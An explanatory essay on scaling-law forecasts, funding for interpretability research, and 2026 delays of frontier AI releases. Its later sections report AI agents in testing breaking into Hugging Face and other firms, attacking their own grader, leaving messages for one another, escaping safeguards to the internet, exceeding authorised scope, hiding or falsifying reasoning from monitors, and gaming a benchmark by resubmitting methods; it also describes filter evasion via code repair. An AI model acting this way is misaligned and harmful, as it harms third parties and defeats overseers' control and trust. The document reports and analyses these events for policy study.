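Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the published constants were wrong. They recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of dots on a graph and refitted the formula. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had caused part of the error. The original researchers confirmed that the fitting program had also stopped too early. The published constants implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per weight, whereas the corrected ones give about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

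| Model and constants | E | Too few weights | Too little training | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, published | 1.690 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Gopher, corrected | 1.817 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla, published | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Chinchilla, corrected | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

The two sets of constants give nearly the same losses for existing models, but they imply different limits on how far the loss can fall. For a model with ten times Chinchilla's weights and ten times its data, the published constants give a loss of 1.81, slightly below 1.817, the lowest loss any model can reach under the corrected constants. The formula is therefore much more reliable for predicting the loss of the next model than of one several generations away.

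The formula's practical advice has held up better than its constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed that developers should increase weights and data roughly together. Researchers are still working on how to fit the formula, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) points out that the usual choice of starting values is only a rule of thumb.

A scaling law also summarises past results without explaining them. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) may have begun to explain one in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They predict how fast the loss falls with more data, using two properties of the text: how quickly the statistical connection between two tokens weakens as they get further apart, and how much easier the next token becomes to guess with more context. Their formula has no adjustable constants and closely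 matched the results of models they trained on simple stories and Wikipedia articles. This is a prediction from theory, but it concerns average loss, and the experiments were fairly small.

### Why average loss doesn't reveal particular skills

Suppose one token in 100,000 comes from code that exploits a security flaw, and the loss on those tokens falls from 5 in an old model to 1 in a new one. The new model is much better at writing such code, but this improvement lowers the average loss by only 0.00004, about a thousandth of the difference between the published and corrected predictions for Chinchilla.

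A smooth improvement can also produce a sudden change in what a model can do. If a break-in requires 20 steps and a model completes each one 70 per cent of the time, it succeeds about once in 1,200 attempts. At 90 per cent per step it succeeds 12 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent, 82 per cent of the time. A tester who recorded only complete break-ins would probably see no difference among several weak models, then a large improvement in a stronger one. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), such abilities are hard to predict because smaller models all appear to perform the same.

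In this example, measuring each step separately would let the tester see the improvement coming. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), better measures remove only some of the irregularity in real tasks. Performance on some tasks gets worse as models grow, and on others it gets worse and then better. For instance, a model that predicts text more accurately might also repeat a common mistake more reliably.

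Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined existing data on how task performance changes with loss. Performance closely followed a simple trend in only 39 per cent of cases, and apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. If each dangerous skill had the same 39 per cent chance of following a simple trend, independently of the others, the chance that five of them would all do so would be below 1 per cent.

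There is some evidence that loss and capabilities are more closely connected. *Small-Scale Experiments* describes research in which models trained on the same data had the same capabilities when they had the same loss, even if they differed in size and design. But a developer couldn't use this finding to predict what a model will be able to do at a loss that no model has yet reached. Companies also change their data from one model to the next, and the Chinchilla formula doesn't cover the later training they use to shape a model's behavior.

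This is a problem for Pachocki's proposal to set common limits based on perplexity. Two companies' models could have the same perplexity on the same text and still differ in their ability to break into computers if one company trained its model on far more security work.

### Whether a compact theory exists

Simon and his 13 co-authors think a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging, and they call it "learning mechanics". It would describe training and its results the way physics describes moving objects. As evidence, they cite cases that mathematicians can already solve, results for infinitely wide networks, and scaling laws. They also note that quite different networks often end up alike. For example, two image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random starting point.

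They admit that theory plays little part in the daily work of building models, and they list ten open problems that they expect a theory to solve within the next decade, including predicting the exponents in scaling laws and defining "feature". A release pause that waited for this theory could therefore last ten years even if the theory's supporters are right.

Nguyen is more doubtful, though he cites their work as a possible beginning. He argues that in most engineering, reliable technology has come from understanding, whereas AI developers have substituted testing for it. Bigger models kept getting better, so companies had less need to explain them. The Stanford physicist Surya Ganguli says of the same gap, "It's imperative that the science catches up with the engineering." In the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Three reasons why universities are crucial for understanding AI*,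 he calls for a concerted effort by universities, because companies have little reason to share what they learn. He leads a collaboration of 17 principal investigators at 12 universities.

Some sceptics think no amount of effort will produce a compact theory. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) compares training to other complex systems in which small differences at the start can have large effects later. Each change to the weights also affects the next change. Removing these properties might change how networks learn, so some of the obscurity may be permanent.

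Others argue from the complexity of the finished model. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) cites a theorem that any explanation much simpler than a model must be wrong about some inputs. It also cites the physicist Stephen Wolfram, who argues that the only way to learn what some processes will do is to run them. He thinks that forcing a network to be understandable would stop it from using such processes.

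This argument applies to the network that memorised random labels. Predicting the network's answer for every training image requires a description about as long as the list of 50,000 labels, because random labels can't be summarised any more briefly. But the argument leaves out overall results such as the network's score on new images, which anyone can predict will be about 10 per cent. A theory can therefore be exactly right about something important even if it gets most details wrong or doesn't cover them.

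Simon and colleagues make much the same reply. They don't want a theory that describes everything, which they compare to a map as large as the world. They answer the objection that people have been trying for decades by arguing that today's large networks are recent, experiments on them are quick, and other major sciences also took decades to develop.

This reply defends the theory well but is less helpful to anyone deciding whether to release a model. Learning mechanics aims to predict average behaviour accurately and puts less weight on worst-case guarantees, while the people who worry about release mostly fear rare, extreme behaviour. Nobody knows whether a tendency to deceive depends more on broad features of the training data, in which case a theory of averages might predict it, or on small accidents during training, in which case even a very good theory might not.

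### Using theory before a release

When a company decides whether to release a model, it can already measure the model's loss and test its skills, so a forecast of either adds little. Forecasts are more useful before training, when they could help a company or a government decide whether to begin a run. Present theory is therefore more useful for a pause on training than for a pause on releases.

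A loss forecast could still serve as a check if a regulator required developers to submit one before training and explain any large difference afterwards. A loss well above the forecast might mean a fault in the data or the training program. A loss well below it might mean that a new method works better than expected and that earlier test results are a poor guide. Either would be a good reason for more testing, but a dangerous skill could appear without visibly changing the loss, so a match with the forecast would not be a good reason to test less.

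Forecasts of particular skills could help testers decide what to look for first. But a trend appeared in only 39 per cent of cases, so no regulator should let a company skip a test for a dangerous skill just because a trend suggests the model will lack it.

For a few systems, mathematicians can offer much stronger assurance through formal verification, which means proving that a program always meets an exact condition. Nguyen describes proofs that small changes to an input won't alter a network's answer, and that a machine controlled by a network stays within safe limits. A regulator could reasonably ask for such a proof for a small network that controls a valve. The methods are hard to apply to networks as large as today's language models, and nobody has written an exact condition for "does not deceive its users".

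## Whether public money is what the research lacks

Governments and charities already pay for some research into how neural networks work, but the sums are small. Supporters of a public project think much more money would bring results sooner. Whether it would depends on whether money is the main thing researchers lack. They might instead lack computing power, access to the best models, trained people, or agreement about which questions to answer.

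### Existing programmes and their budgets

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, launched a grant fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. The fund had grown to £27 million by the time it announced its first 60 awards, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. That averages about £450,000 per project, though the institute's page *The Alignment Project* gives a range from £50,000 to £1 million.

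Some of this money is private, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, about a fifth of the total. Anthropic, Microsoft and several charities also contributed, as did public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia. Amazon offered up to £5 million in computing credits at the launch, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

Only some of the 60 projects study how networks work. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose outcomes should follow a known probability distribution, which could make the results of training easier to predict. Another team, led by economists at Yale and MIT, is instead studying rules and incentives for AI systems.

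In June 2026 DARPA and the National Science Foundation announced AI Forge, a program that will pay universities to work on interpretability, keeping AI systems under control and protecting them from attack. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for applicants, describes these problems as "underfunded and under-explored" because solving them brings companies no immediate profit. This supports the case for public money, although DARPA was writing about national security.

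DARPA first planned awards of $750,000 to $3 million or more, then capped the first round at $1.5 million per project. Its page on the programme gives no total budget. In August 2026, AI Forge's website showed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. The programme later published a second list of research challenges, in *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, and planned to release its next schedule on 23 October.

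The NSF also gave $9 million in 2024 to the National Deep Inference Fabric, which David Bau leads at Northeastern University. The project lets researchers remotely run experiments on the insides of large open-weights models.

Private donors pay for similar work. The Simons Foundation gives Ganguli's collaboration on the physics of learning up to $2 million a year for four years, and may extend the grant for three more. Split evenly among its 17 principal investigators, that is about $118,000 each per year, including overheads. Schmidt Sciences, a charity that Eric Schmidt and his wife founded, invited proposals in 2026 for detecting and correcting deception in language models. It offered $300,000 to $1 million per project and said a much larger sum might follow if the pilot showed real progress.

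Europe has not built the institution that the Centre for Future Generations proposed. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki called for about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on no more than five sites, and criticised earlier plans for focusing narrowly on helping scientists use AI. In February 2025 von der Leyen compared a €20 billion plan for computing centres called "gigafactories" to CERN. That November the Commission launched RAISE, a pilot programme mainly for using AI in science.

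The United States has also found it easier to fund the use of AI than research into understanding it. In July 2026, four months after inviting proposals, the Department of Energy made 278 awards under its Genesis Mission (UW–Madison, 2026). The university's five awards were worth $500,000 to $750,000 each. If the others were similar, the department awarded between $139 million and $209 million in total.

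### The sums beside industry spending

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, mostly on data centres and chips, according to a count Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. At that rate they spend as much as the whole Alignment Project every 26 minutes.

| Spending | Who pays | Approximate amount | Multiple of the Alignment Project |
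|---|---|---|---|
| National Deep Inference Fabric | US government | $9 million | 0.25 |
| Simons collaboration, if it runs for seven years | Private charity | Up to $14 million | 0.4 |
| Alignment Project | Governments, companies and charities | $36 million | 1 |
| Genesis Mission, first awards | US government | $139–209 million | 4–6 |
| Foundational research in the proposed European project | EU, member countries and companies | At least $9 billion | 240 |
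| The whole of that project | EU, member countries and companies | $35–41 billion | 1,000 |
| Four companies' capital spending, 2026 | Companies | $725 billion | 20,000 |

The last row is spending on equipment that the companies expect to earn money from, not a research budget. The table also leaves out AI companies' own spending on interpretability, which could easily exceed all the grants. The table shows that rich countries could afford far more research, but researchers might not be able to use the money well.

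Some good researchers are probably going without money, and the Alignment Project's applications give a rough idea of how much they could use. The institute received over 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. At the average grant, the other 41 on the shortlist would have cost about £18 million. The institute had said it would open another round in the summer, but later said on its website that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. It did expect to offer other academic grants.

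Funding all 800 applications, including many that reviewers thought weak, would have cost about £360 million, roughly a twentieth of what the Centre for Future Generations would reserve for foundational research. But nobody could ask for more than £1 million, so the applications aren't evidence of what researchers would propose if they could ask for £50 million.

### Computing power, access and people

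Funders can supply computing power fairly easily. AI Forge doesn't count cloud computing toward its $1.5 million cap and sets no fixed limit on it, and Schmidt Sciences lets researchers use its chips. Many experiments also need little equipment. Computing costs will rise as researchers study agents that work for days, because finding a fault that appears only once in many long runs takes a lot of computing.

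Access to the best models is harder to buy. AI Forge promises access to frontier models through the cloud and tells applicants to estimate how many credits they need. If these are ordinary customer credits, researchers will be able to send a model questions but not record its activations. One of the programme's first interpretability challenges is to find the causes of long-term failures "without access to model internals". A method for doing this would be useful to anyone who buys AI from a company, but it can't settle whether a model recognised a test without showing it in its output.

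Ganguli told the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences that "walls of secrecy are being erected around these frontier AI companies". Governments can sometimes get access that professors can't. The UK institute, for instance, reports priority access to top models. A legal right to examine models would cost far less than building new ones, though someone would still have to keep the weights secure.

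Trained people are scarce too. Reddel and Pataki cite a study that found that 55 per cent of top AI talent is in the United States and Britain, and they warn that companies could easily outbid a public project. They suggest hiring well-known researchers who will attract others, as the British safety institute did with Geoffrey Irving and the American one did with Paul Christiano. This seems to have worked in Britain, where the institute says it has recruited over 100 technical staff, far more than EuroHPC's entire workforce in 2023.

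If the number of researchers grows slowly, a sudden increase in funding mostly raises spending per researcher. Suppose $100 million supports 500 people at $200,000 each. If the budget doubles but the field gains only 100 people in the first year, spending per person rises to $333,000. Some of the increase would pay for useful equipment and assistants, but some would go to higher salaries for people already doing the work.

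Governments also exclude people who could help. Only American citizens and permanent residents can lead an AI Forge project, and staff at the national laboratories can't take part. Each university may submit one proposal per round, whether it is MIT or a small college. These rules may make sense for security or fairness, but a larger budget wouldn't make up for the researchers they keep out.

### Whether researchers agree on the questions

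In the 2023 Vox article *Panic about overhyped AI risk*, Kaushik and Korda object to comparing AI with nuclear weapons. They argue that a nuclear weapon is built for destruction and only states control it, whereas AI includes everything from social media algorithms to medical diagnosis, and private citizens can use it. Byrd quotes their further objection that AI researchers have thousands of different ideas about what safety means. If so, a government could hire all of them and still not have a unified project.

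Researchers do disagree a lot. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with AI safety experts, reports more opposition to the field's standard views than the interviewer expected. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, consider a simple definition under which any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety. They find that even this definition conflicts with how many people in the field talk about their work.

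Sciences often start this way. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot found the limit on how efficient a heat engine can be, although he thought heat was a kind of fluid. His result still held after physicists abandoned that theory. In *We have no Science of safe AI*, the International Centre for Future Generations, the think tank behind the European proposal, even treats the lack of an established science as a reason to fund one.

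But Carnot knew what he was trying to calculate, and engineers could measure how much work an engine did. Disagreement about theories does little harm if everyone accepts the same tests. A project on neural networks could therefore start without an agreed definition of safety, as long as it had narrower questions whose answers people could check.

AI Forge has made some progress towards this. Eight frontier AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies helped choose its research challenges. The NSF counts 15 challenges in the first report, and the second list has nine. Most are still very broad, such as how to make AI agents' planning and tool use understandable to the people overseeing them. Two teams could both claim to have solved that challenge, and nobody would know which was right.

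Schmidt Sciences sets a clearer test: it wants interpretability tools that detect deception better than methods that don't use a model's weights. It is also interested in results showing where simpler methods of changing a model's behaviour work better. Starting with a small pilot and paying more if it succeeds limits how much a funder can waste on a bad idea.

Without good tests, governments have fewer ways to use their money. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* makes three recommendations:

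1. Fund basic interpretability research and make it a strategic priority in the government's research plan. Besides grants, the government could offer prizes and tax credits, or promise to buy tools that nobody has built yet.
2. Sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups, so that they can look for weaknesses in models meant for high-stakes work and try to fix them.
3. Prefer more interpretable systems when buying AI, and count the lack of understanding of a model as a cost.

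The government could give grants and sign agreements now, but to award a prize or favour one company's model, it would need a way to measure interpretability. The memo's author admits that a ranking is hard to define at present and that standard measures may be premature, but thinks research funded under the first two recommendations could help develop them. It seems right to fund that research first.

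### Anthropic's automated researchers

AI may relieve the shortage of people for some of this work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to train faults out of small language models. They did the research largely at Anthropic, which sells the model that powered the agents. The ten faults were:

- agreeing with a user's false beliefs;
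- obeying harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak;
- following instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output;
- seeking power;
- deceiving people under pressure;
- making claims that a source doesn't support;
- social bias;
- revealing private information;
- exploiting loopholes in a task; and
- hiding uncertainty.

For each fault, four agents first surveyed earlier research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results. An agent would propose a training method, write it up before seeing how well it worked, and send its code to an automated reviewer. If the reviewer approved, the agent trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. The rules banned copying answers from a stronger model, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

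A separate program scored each method on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. The program then took the geometric mean of the results, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. Closing 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 of the gaps gives 0.29, while closing 0.7, 0.7 and nothing gives zero. An agent therefore couldn't do well by improving on one benchmark and neglecting another.

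For all ten faults, the agents' top method also improved the model on a benchmark they had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues asked 28 people, who averaged two and a half years' experience in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the faults. Each had up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. At about $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a person, five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, not counting chips, while one person working for eight hours would cost $1,200.

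Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, because the people couldn't see their results and try again. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150, which inflates it. If 150 equally good methods had random scoring errors of about three points, the luckiest would score about eight points above the average. The researchers caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a luckier score.

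The experiment still weakens the case for hiring thousands of people to try out training methods. Agents that Chen and colleagues gave a human idea to start from did no better than agents that chose their own direction. A public project might do more with a smaller staff who decide what to measure, build the tests and check what the agents find. It could then use extra money to buy computing power for more experiments, without waiting years to train more researchers.

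That works only if people can check the results. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much alignment research is too vague to check reliably. Even if no AI tries to sabotage the work, agents could make systematic mistakes that neither people nor other agents notice, and a developer could wrongly conclude that its next model was safe. Irving, who called alignment "under-resourced" when the Alignment Project began, co-wrote the paper, so he evidently doesn't think more resources would be enough.

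Suppose agents produce 1,000 findings and 50 are wrong. If reviewers catch 90 per cent of the mistakes, five get through. If they catch only 20 per cent, 40 get through. At that rate, a project that runs ten times as many agents will accept 400 false findings. Chen and colleagues avoided much of this problem by choosing faults that existing benchmarks could measure.

The experiment also shows little about whether AI can help people understand networks. The agents were rewarded for improving the model's behaviour, not for explaining what had caused its faults. Interpretability did help them with jailbreaks, but they relied on an existing discovery. Their methods included editing a direction in the model's activations that earlier researchers had linked to refusing requests. A lower score for deception might mean that the model had become more honest, or only that it no longer deceived people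 in situations like those tested.

Agents could do similar work on understanding deep learning wherever results can be scored, for example by how well an explanation predicts a neuron's activations or how many planted faults a method finds. Nobody has a comparable score for finding dangerous tendencies that no one has thought of, so people would have to invent one before a government could pay for agents to raise it.

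## What happened when releases were held back

Developers have held back particular models since 2019, and in June 2026 the American government shut down two that people were already using. Nobody has yet kept all new models off the market until researchers understood them, but these cases show what people did with the extra time, what they lost by waiting, and what ended the delays.

### Three early delays

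In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but published only a version less than a tenth of that size. It feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

During those nine months, OpenAI watched for misuse and worked with universities to study how convincing the model's text was and how well software could detect it. It reported no strong evidence of misuse. The delay cost OpenAI little, since it had no product to sell yet. Outsiders could use the smaller versions to check some of the findings. In August, two recent graduates published their own model of about the same size as the full GPT-2, so by then withholding the full model kept little from anyone.

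Romero (2026), in *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing*, calls this caution "born out of ignorance", because OpenAI didn't know what the model could do. That makes it one of the closest cases to delaying a release in order to understand the model. But OpenAI wanted to learn how people would use the text, not how the network produced it.

Anthropic finished training its first Claude chatbot in the summer of 2022. Amodei kept it inside the company for more safety testing, partly because he didn't want to start a race. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and the race began anyway. The decision to wait probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, according to Time's *Inside Anthropic*. Amodei told the magazine he suspected the decision was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

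A much shorter delay came in February 2025, when Anthropic's safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help someone make biological weapons. Amodei postponed the launch during a funding round. After almost a week of tests, the staff concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it (Infobae, *El dilema de Anthropic*, 2025, relaying Bloomberg). The delay was short because the staff had a specific question that tests could answer.

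### Claude Mythos, February to June 2026

Anthropic held back Claude Mythos for about four months. When the company announced a preview in April, it said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic, Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

Anthropic gave a group of companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, access to the model so that they could repair their software before anyone else had a similar one. A release pause with restricted access would give defenders the same kind of head start. But an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day of the announcement, according to Tech Trenches, a blog by a software developer who is very critical of Anthropic.

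On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations could use, but has more filters. If someone asks about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the filters may pass the question to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions and sometimes affected harmless requests, according to Boing Boing's *Anthropic's most powerful model comes with a kill switch aimed at you*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had also been downgrading certain requests without telling users, and changed this practice after they complained.

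Anthropic also began keeping customers' requests and the model's answers for 30 days. InfoQ (2026) explains that some attacks show up only across many requests. For example, if a filter stops 999 of every 1,000 attempts to get forbidden help, someone who tries 1,000 times still has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A filter that judges each request separately doesn't take the other 999 attempts into account. The new rule led Microsoft to remove Fable 5 from an internal tool, because Microsoft's policy doesn't allow a supplier to keep such data.

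In October Amodei wrote that the delay had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that the company made substantial sacrifices through this and other choices Amodei lists, but thinks other considerations forced it to make several of them.

Outsiders could check more in this case than in most. The partner companies used the model, and government testers in the United States and Britain helped attack the filters before the June launch. But Anthropic alone decided when the filters were good enough. It was waiting for better safeguards and for other companies to fix their software, and by June it had not claimed to know how the network found software flaws.

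### The suspension of Fable 5

On Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, the White House imposed export controls that shut down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon had told officials about a problem narrower than a universal jailbreak, which works on almost any request. Testers had spent thousands of hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none, according to Quartz (2026).

In *AI #173*, Mowshowitz describes the problem as little more than asking Fable 5 to fix some code. The model would refuse to attack a server but would repair a program's weaknesses, and anyone who read the repairs could work out how to attack the original version. Officials said the model could return once Anthropic fixed this. Mowshowitz thinks a fix was impossible, because a model has to recognise insecure code to write secure code. He adds that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 easily found the same weaknesses.

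If he is right, the suspension deprived customers of a useful model without denying attackers much. It lasted at least a week, and Anthropic was selling a newer version of Fable by November. The public couldn't check the government's reasons at the time, and mostly learned that officials and the company disagreed about what a fix would look like. A rule that kept models off the market until someone understood them could cause the same problems.

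### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

In August OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Critical is the top level on OpenAI's own scale of dangerous capabilities. The company began releasing the model in September, but the public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full abilities. OpenAI was waiting for safeguards, as Anthropic had with Mythos. Customers got most of the model within weeks, so this probably sacrificed less than withholding all of it. But OpenAI both wrote and applied the scale, so outsiders had to trust much of its judgement.

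OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. Its researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Filters on users' requests couldn't solve this problem, because a user with an innocent task could have set off the harm.

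OpenAI gave up a release it had planned for October after finding in its own tests that the model overstepped its instructions. Because the tests were internal, most of what outsiders know comes from what the company and its staff have told the press. Understanding the network would have helped most in this case, because to fix such a model, a developer needs to know why it oversteps its instructions and whether more training has removed the cause or only taught the model to behave during tests.

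### What Anthropic announced on 30 November

In his second essay on pacing, Amodei announced limits on releases, on training and on internal use.

Anthropic is limiting releases until it gets better at detecting and preventing misuse. Press accounts of the limit's scope differ. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters report, describes a pause on the general release of new frontier models and a delay to one model's full internal deployment. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* describes a hold on only some frontier models. Under both accounts, customers keep the models they already have. Amodei called the delays to internal and commercial launches "costly", according to Scripps News.

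The limit on training delayed the start of pretraining for the next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Smaller research projects continue. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

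Anthropic is using the time mainly to protect its model weights from theft and to improve alignment. It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and started replacing other companies' software with its own. It has already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is now moving more than 100 others. Mathur also reports that the company is improving its training data and checking whether major changes to its methods would make models harder to monitor. That check involves some understanding of the models, but Amodei didn't delay training until there was an explanation of how they work.

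Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

A 14-day wait delays research by less than 14 days, because the staff can keep working with the previous model. If the new model would make research *s* times as fast, the time lost is

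14 × (1 − 1/s) days.

The wait delays a company by just under five days when *s* is 1.5 and by about 11 days when *s* is 5. It therefore slows the company most when AI is speeding up its research most, which is also when slowing it is most useful.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) thinks the offer is hopelessly small. He compares it to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He supposes that runaway self-improvement might take six more generations of Claude. Six waits would then delay it by at most 84 days, or by 28 if *s* is 1.5.

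Lifland is more positive. He estimates that if Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and the automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, he estimates delays of about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for office work. He considers the 14-day wait more useful than the six-week delay to pretraining, partly because the wait gives a company practice at slowing down.

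### Whether outsiders can verify the delay

Anthropic had kept selling new models throughout the autumn. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay on slowing down. On 9 November, three weeks before the second essay, it released Fable 5.2 to the public and Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations. "We called for pacing, not pausing," Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, told CNBC, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

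Anthropic's shares started trading on 19 November. On the day of the announcement they opened about 7 per cent higher and closed up 15.9 per cent, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is poor evidence of what investors thought about the delay, because a major stock index added the company that day and funds that follow the index had to buy its shares.

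The more serious objection from the blogger at Tech Trenches, who also points out the index buying, is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts, and that the company decides when it has done enough. An outsider can't easily tell a deliberate delay from a missed deadline, and one critic on social media accused Anthropic of rebranding a missed deadline as moral restraint.

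The company's October share filing is some evidence that the delay was real, because it already mentioned a postponement of "more than a month" and a false statement in it could bring legal trouble. The Tech Trenches blogger accepts that there was some delay. But the filing gave protection against theft as the reason, while the essay a month later also gave alignment.

The 14-day wait has the same weakness. Much of the work that makes a model safer also makes it more useful, so someone has to decide which research counts as safety. Amodei suggests an outside evaluator could judge this, but the Tech Trenches blogger points out that Amodei doesn't promise anyone will check the 14 days or publish a record of how staff used the model.

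Independent evaluators inside Anthropic could establish when pretraining began and what each new model did in its first two weeks, if they could read the logs of the company's computers. In September Amodei promised such evaluators desks, badges, access to staff and the right to publish without the company's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information but not findings it disliked, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks inside the company from August to October. Mowshowitz writes in his post on the second essay that evaluators haven't received all the access an employee has, partly because companies have commercial secrets to protect. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

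### The attack on Hugging Face and other accidents in testing

A release pause would not have stopped the work that led to some of 2026's most alarming accidents. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. They attacked targets that nobody had given them and tried to break into the system that was grading them. METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

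Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, and OpenAI announced about a week later that its agents were responsible. OpenAI could record everything its agents did, but according to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, it discovered only after the attack that models it had been training for months could leave messages for one another.

Other developers had similar accidents during testing, none of which depended on a public release. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. Google reported that Gemini had done the same to three companies during tests in May, and Meta said its Muse model had got into another company's systems during a test run by an outside firm.

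Some of these accidents happened because the test required a dangerous model. Anthropic had switched off its models' usual safeguards against hacking to find out what the models could do without them. A developer that holds a model back for longer will probably run more tests of this kind, so a release pause could make these accidents more common unless the developer also improves its test environments.

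Both companies responded by pausing some of their training as well. Anthropic stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and each team had to meet set security standards before returning to its old work (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet without permission (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Both companies were waiting for better security and control, and they paused activities that a release pause would have allowed.

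### The widening gap between internal and public models

In August Anthropic disclosed that its staff were heavily using an unreleased model it called "Model 2" for programming, work by AI agents and producing data. The company said Model 2 was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks and that it had no plans to release the model. Axios reported that the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

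This kind of gap can grow even if companies hold each model back for the same length of time. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI had probably caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up. At twice the old speed, a four-month hold leaves the public as far behind as an eight-month hold used to. Across METR's range, a four-month hold matches an old hold of five to 12 months.

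Filters also widen the gap. The public and Anthropic's vetted partners may have the same underlying model, but only the partners can use all of its abilities. Howard feared that powerful AI would leave a few insiders with abilities that nobody else has. That outcome is therefore becoming more realistic, although companies have kept releasing models.

In late November, some OpenAI and Anthropic employees told Axios their internal models were advancing so quickly that the companies could no longer release them safely. Researchers said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false version of it to the people monitoring them, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic staff warn unreleased AI models are too powerful to release* (2026). Staff at both companies were debating whether to release future frontier models to the public at all.

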